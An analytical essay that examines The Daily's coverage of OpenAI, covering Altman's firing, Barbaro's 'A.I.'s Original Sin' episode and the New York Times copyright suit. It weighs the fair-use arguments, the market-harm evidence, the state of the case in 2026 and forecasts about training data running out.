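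After Altman's return, The Daily ran a long interview with him that Roose and Newton had recorded for Hard Fork on November 15, two days before the firing. They had asked about copyright, open-source development and how to avoid the worst outcomes from AI. *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman* presented the conversation as a way to understand why he had become "a figure of controversy" inside OpenAI. The interview could explain his views on AI, but it was recorded too early for questions about the dismissal. Toner declined to comment when Newton emailed her the weekend of the firing. When The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he said, "That will be a better question for them."

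## How did Barbaro cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work while the Times was suing OpenAI?

On December 27, 2023, less than six weeks after OpenAI's board fired Altman, the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to build their chatbots. The Daily doesn't seem to have made an episode about the filing. Barbaro took up the subject on April 16, 2024, in "A.I.'s Original Sin", with Metz as his guest. He told listeners about the lawsuit, but several of his remarks favored the paper's side of a legal question that no court had yet decided.

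### A shortage of words

The episode drew on an investigation that Metz and four colleagues had published ten days earlier, *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.* Language models generally improve with more training text, and in late 2021 OpenAI was running short of good English text on the internet. So its researchers used a speech-to-text program to transcribe at least a million hours of YouTube videos.

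Google owns YouTube, and its rules restrict this kind of copying. Metz and his colleagues reported that some people at Google knew what OpenAI was doing and kept quiet, because Google was also training its models on YouTube transcripts. Google said it did not know about OpenAI's practices. At Meta, managers and lawyers discussed using copyrighted work even if it led to lawsuits, because negotiating licences would take too long. The Times had recordings of those meetings.

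The recordings are the strongest evidence because they preserve what people at Meta said before anyone sued over the copying. The account of Google's silence depends on unnamed sources and on a motive that Google would dispute. None of the evidence proves that the copying was illegal. OpenAI may have broken YouTube's terms without infringing the video creators' copyright, and a manager can expect a lawsuit without admitting that the company would lose.

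### "The business side"

Barbaro made his disclosure when the conversation reached the lawsuits, saying that the business side of the Times had filed the suit and that the people behind the reporting and the episode were not involved. That was a natural place to mention it, but listeners had already heard how the companies gathered their data and had not been told that the Times had a financial interest in the subject. A sentence in the introduction would have served them better.

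The disclosure covers only who decided to sue. It can't show that the lawsuit had no influence on the journalists, who work for a company that could win or lose a great deal of money. The articles in dispute presumably include some of their own, and a reporter may resent a company for copying his work even if he has never met the paper's lawyers.

A disclosure doesn't show which stories a news organisation passed over, either. The Daily also seems to have made no episode about the May 2024 dispute in which the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like hers, and OpenAI withdrew it.

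OpenAI has made the opposite complaint about the paper's disclosures. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* accuses the Times of placing notices about the suit in the middle of news stories and so turning its coverage into "a platform for its legal arguments". This complaint is weak, since a newspaper that hid its lawsuit would deserve much harsher criticism. But one of the company's examples, from August 2024, does give the Times's claim without OpenAI's denial. OpenAI also says that the Times barely covered two court rulings in June 2025 that favoured AI developers. If true, that would be a more serious failing, which disclosing the lawsuit could not make up for.

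### "Basically stealing"

Barbaro suggested the phrase "original sin" to Metz to describe how the companies had obtained their data, and the phrase gave the episode its title. He also spoke of "basically stealing" and suggested that a system that needs allegedly stolen data may be "a pretty broken model". Metz was more careful and said both sides had good arguments.

"Basically stealing" may be one of Barbaro's usual summaries, since it fairly condenses what many authors and publishers were alleging. The other two phrases are harder to explain as summaries because they judge the whole technology. Under the ethics handbook's standard for remarks on air, he probably should have attributed all three to someone.

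Calling the copying "stealing" assumes the answer to the legal question. US copyright law permits some copying without permission as fair use, which is by definition "not an infringement". OpenAI says that training a model on public web pages is fair use. If that is right, the company owed the Times nothing for the training, though that may seem unfair to the people who wrote the articles.

The word is easier to defend in ordinary speech, where it covers taking something that the owner was willing to sell. The Times was willing to sell its work. Its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) describes months of negotiations meant to secure "fair value" for that work. OpenAI calls the talks good-faith discussions and says it learned of the lawsuit by reading about it in the Times.

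The word also fits pirating books or breaching a licence better than it fits copying a page that anyone can open in a browser, which is a much less obvious wrong. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers say OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles licensed only for non-commercial use. In a California case, a judge found in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but the judge did not excuse its library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

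"A pretty broken model" is the weakest of the three remarks as an argument. Search engines also depend on copying nearly the whole web, and few people would call them broken. If the courts decide that AI companies must pay, the companies can buy licences, as OpenAI already has from more than 20 publications. AI might then become a more expensive business with fewer competitors. The Department of Justice warns of this in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), arguing that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees.

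### Does a chatbot compete with a newspaper?

The episode's most useful question was whether a chatbot competes with the newspaper whose articles helped to train it. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of it someone copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The purpose counts in the copier's favour if it is "transformative", meaning that the copy does something new rather than merely replacing the original. Competition matters mainly to the fourth factor, although a use that replaces the original will also look less transformative.

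An exchange in OpenAI's court papers shows why the parties disagree. On September 26, 2024, a user asked ChatGPT when Hurricane Helene was expected to make landfall. To answer such a question, ChatGPT sends a query to Bing, receives links and short extracts, and may open some of the pages. It then writes an answer from the facts it finds and links to the sources. The user may then have no reason to visit a news site, which would lose a reader and perhaps some advertising income.

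OpenAI says that this loss doesn't count, because nobody owns facts. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) relies on a 2015 appeals court ruling about Google Books. Google had scanned whole books and showed short extracts to people who searched them. The court accepted that an extract might satisfy someone who wanted only a historical fact, and so cost the author a sale, but held that copyright does not generally protect against such losses. Unlike the California decisions on AI, this ruling binds the New York judge in the Times case.

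OpenAI also says ChatGPT seldom reproduces articles. Its expert searched 20 million conversations and found 24 in which the chatbot had repeated a passage from the publishers' articles word for word. The publishers' experts tried to make the models reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and versions of the models unavailable to ordinary users. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of the text of each. In the Google Books case, the plaintiffs' experts had recovered 16 percent of a book.

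Those numbers are good evidence that hardly anyone uses ChatGPT to read old Times articles for free. They are much weaker evidence on the hurricane question, where the chatbot can replace a visit to the newspaper's website without copying a sentence. OpenAI responds with a study by Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired, which found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' websites any less. OpenAI also says the Times has more subscribers and revenue than ever. But the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT, so Goldfarb's comparison of individual users is better evidence.

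The publishers reply that OpenAI must prove there was no harm. Much of their own evidence is redacted, including Microsoft's internal figures for how much less often people clicked through to news sites from its chatbot, Copilot, than from ordinary Bing results. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, publicly estimated in June 2025 that Google collected 18 pages for every visitor it sent back to a site, while OpenAI collected 1,500.

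They also argue that AI could harm newspapers by flooding the market with cheap articles, even if no article copies another. According to PPC Land, they calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. Vince Chhabria, a California judge, had set out this theory of "market dilution" in 2025, while ruling for Meta on the evidence before him.

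The Department of Justice rejects the theory. It points out that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and that nobody thinks she owed him money whenever she published something. The comparison works for learning, but Didion could not have written a million articles. The hardest question in the case is whether that difference in scale should matter legally. Kang (2026) argues in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that it should not, because a rule that courts invent for AI would also restrict human authors.

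Metz was therefore right that both sides had good arguments. Training on old articles looks easier to defend than fetching current news to answer users' questions, and more than 95 percent of the Times articles in the case are older than OpenAI. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a similar position. It told the court that the training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched web pages in answers probably was not.

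### Where the lawsuit stands

Judge Sidney Stein narrowed the Times's suit in March 2025 but let it go forward (Allyn, 2025, *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*). A dozen similar cases by authors and publishers were soon combined in his Manhattan court. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news publishers, including the Times, each asked him for summary judgment, a decision on the written evidence without a trial.

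For now, the publishers seek judgment only against Microsoft in the part of their motion about what the chatbots write and the pages they fetch. They left OpenAI out of that part because a request to penalise it over its handling of evidence is still pending, not because they concede that ChatGPT's answers are lawful.

Stein accepted 56 briefs from people and organisations that are not parties to the case, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. OpenAI published extracts from 20 that supported it and mentioned none on the other side. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, found that most of the briefs backed the authors and publishers, according to Harfield (2026) in *Majority of … Amicus Briefs Support Plaintiff Copyright Owners*. The number of briefs has no legal weight.

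By late November, the authors and OpenAI had finished their written arguments, but the court had not scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Stein has not ruled on fair use. Any claims that survive could go to trial in 2027.

In the episode, Metz said the companies might have to start from scratch if they lost. OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025) reports that the suit demands billions of dollars and the destruction of ChatGPT's dataset, which would mean starting over, or nearly so. Engineers can delete an article from a dataset, but they can't easily remove its influence from a finished model, because training spreads the effect of every text across billions of numbers. The reliable remedy is to train a new model without the article.

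If the Times wins, damages are the more likely outcome. The publishers want Stein to count them per article rather than per newspaper issue. The Times alone is claiming for 6,030,928 articles, and the usual legal minimum is $750 per infringed work, so the minimum would be about $4.5 billion if every article counted.

### Did the data run out?

The episode also warned that AI companies might use up the available data by 2026. The date matches a 2022 forecast by the research institute Epoch AI that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Two months after the episode, Epoch revised its forecast to say that public human-written text would run out between 2026 and 2032.

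The shortage was real, and it changed how companies build models. Sutskever, by then running his own company, told a research conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet. Progress continued, though a listener might have taken the 2026 date to mean that AI would soon stall. Companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This needs problems with checkable answers and much less new prose. In September 2026 the Department of Justice cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a branch of mathematics.

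The warning about synthetic data, text that one AI model generates to train another, was half right. A model's output contains fewer rare words and unusual ideas than the human writing it learned from. If engineers train a second model only on that output, and a third only on the second's output, the rare material disappears and mistakes accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature three months after the episode.

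But companies rarely train models that way. They mix synthetic text with human writing and throw out the bad examples. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). When a third of the training text consisted of web pages that another model had rephrased, large training runs reached the same accuracy at predicting text five to ten times faster than with web pages alone. Textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch worked much less well, and some of those results resembled the collapse Shumailov had described. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that smaller models became much better at reasoning after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions that its large model had written and the company had filtered.

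Synthetic data doesn't free the companies from the copyright dispute, though. Rephrasing a web page with a model still requires the original page as input, and the model itself was trained on other people's work.
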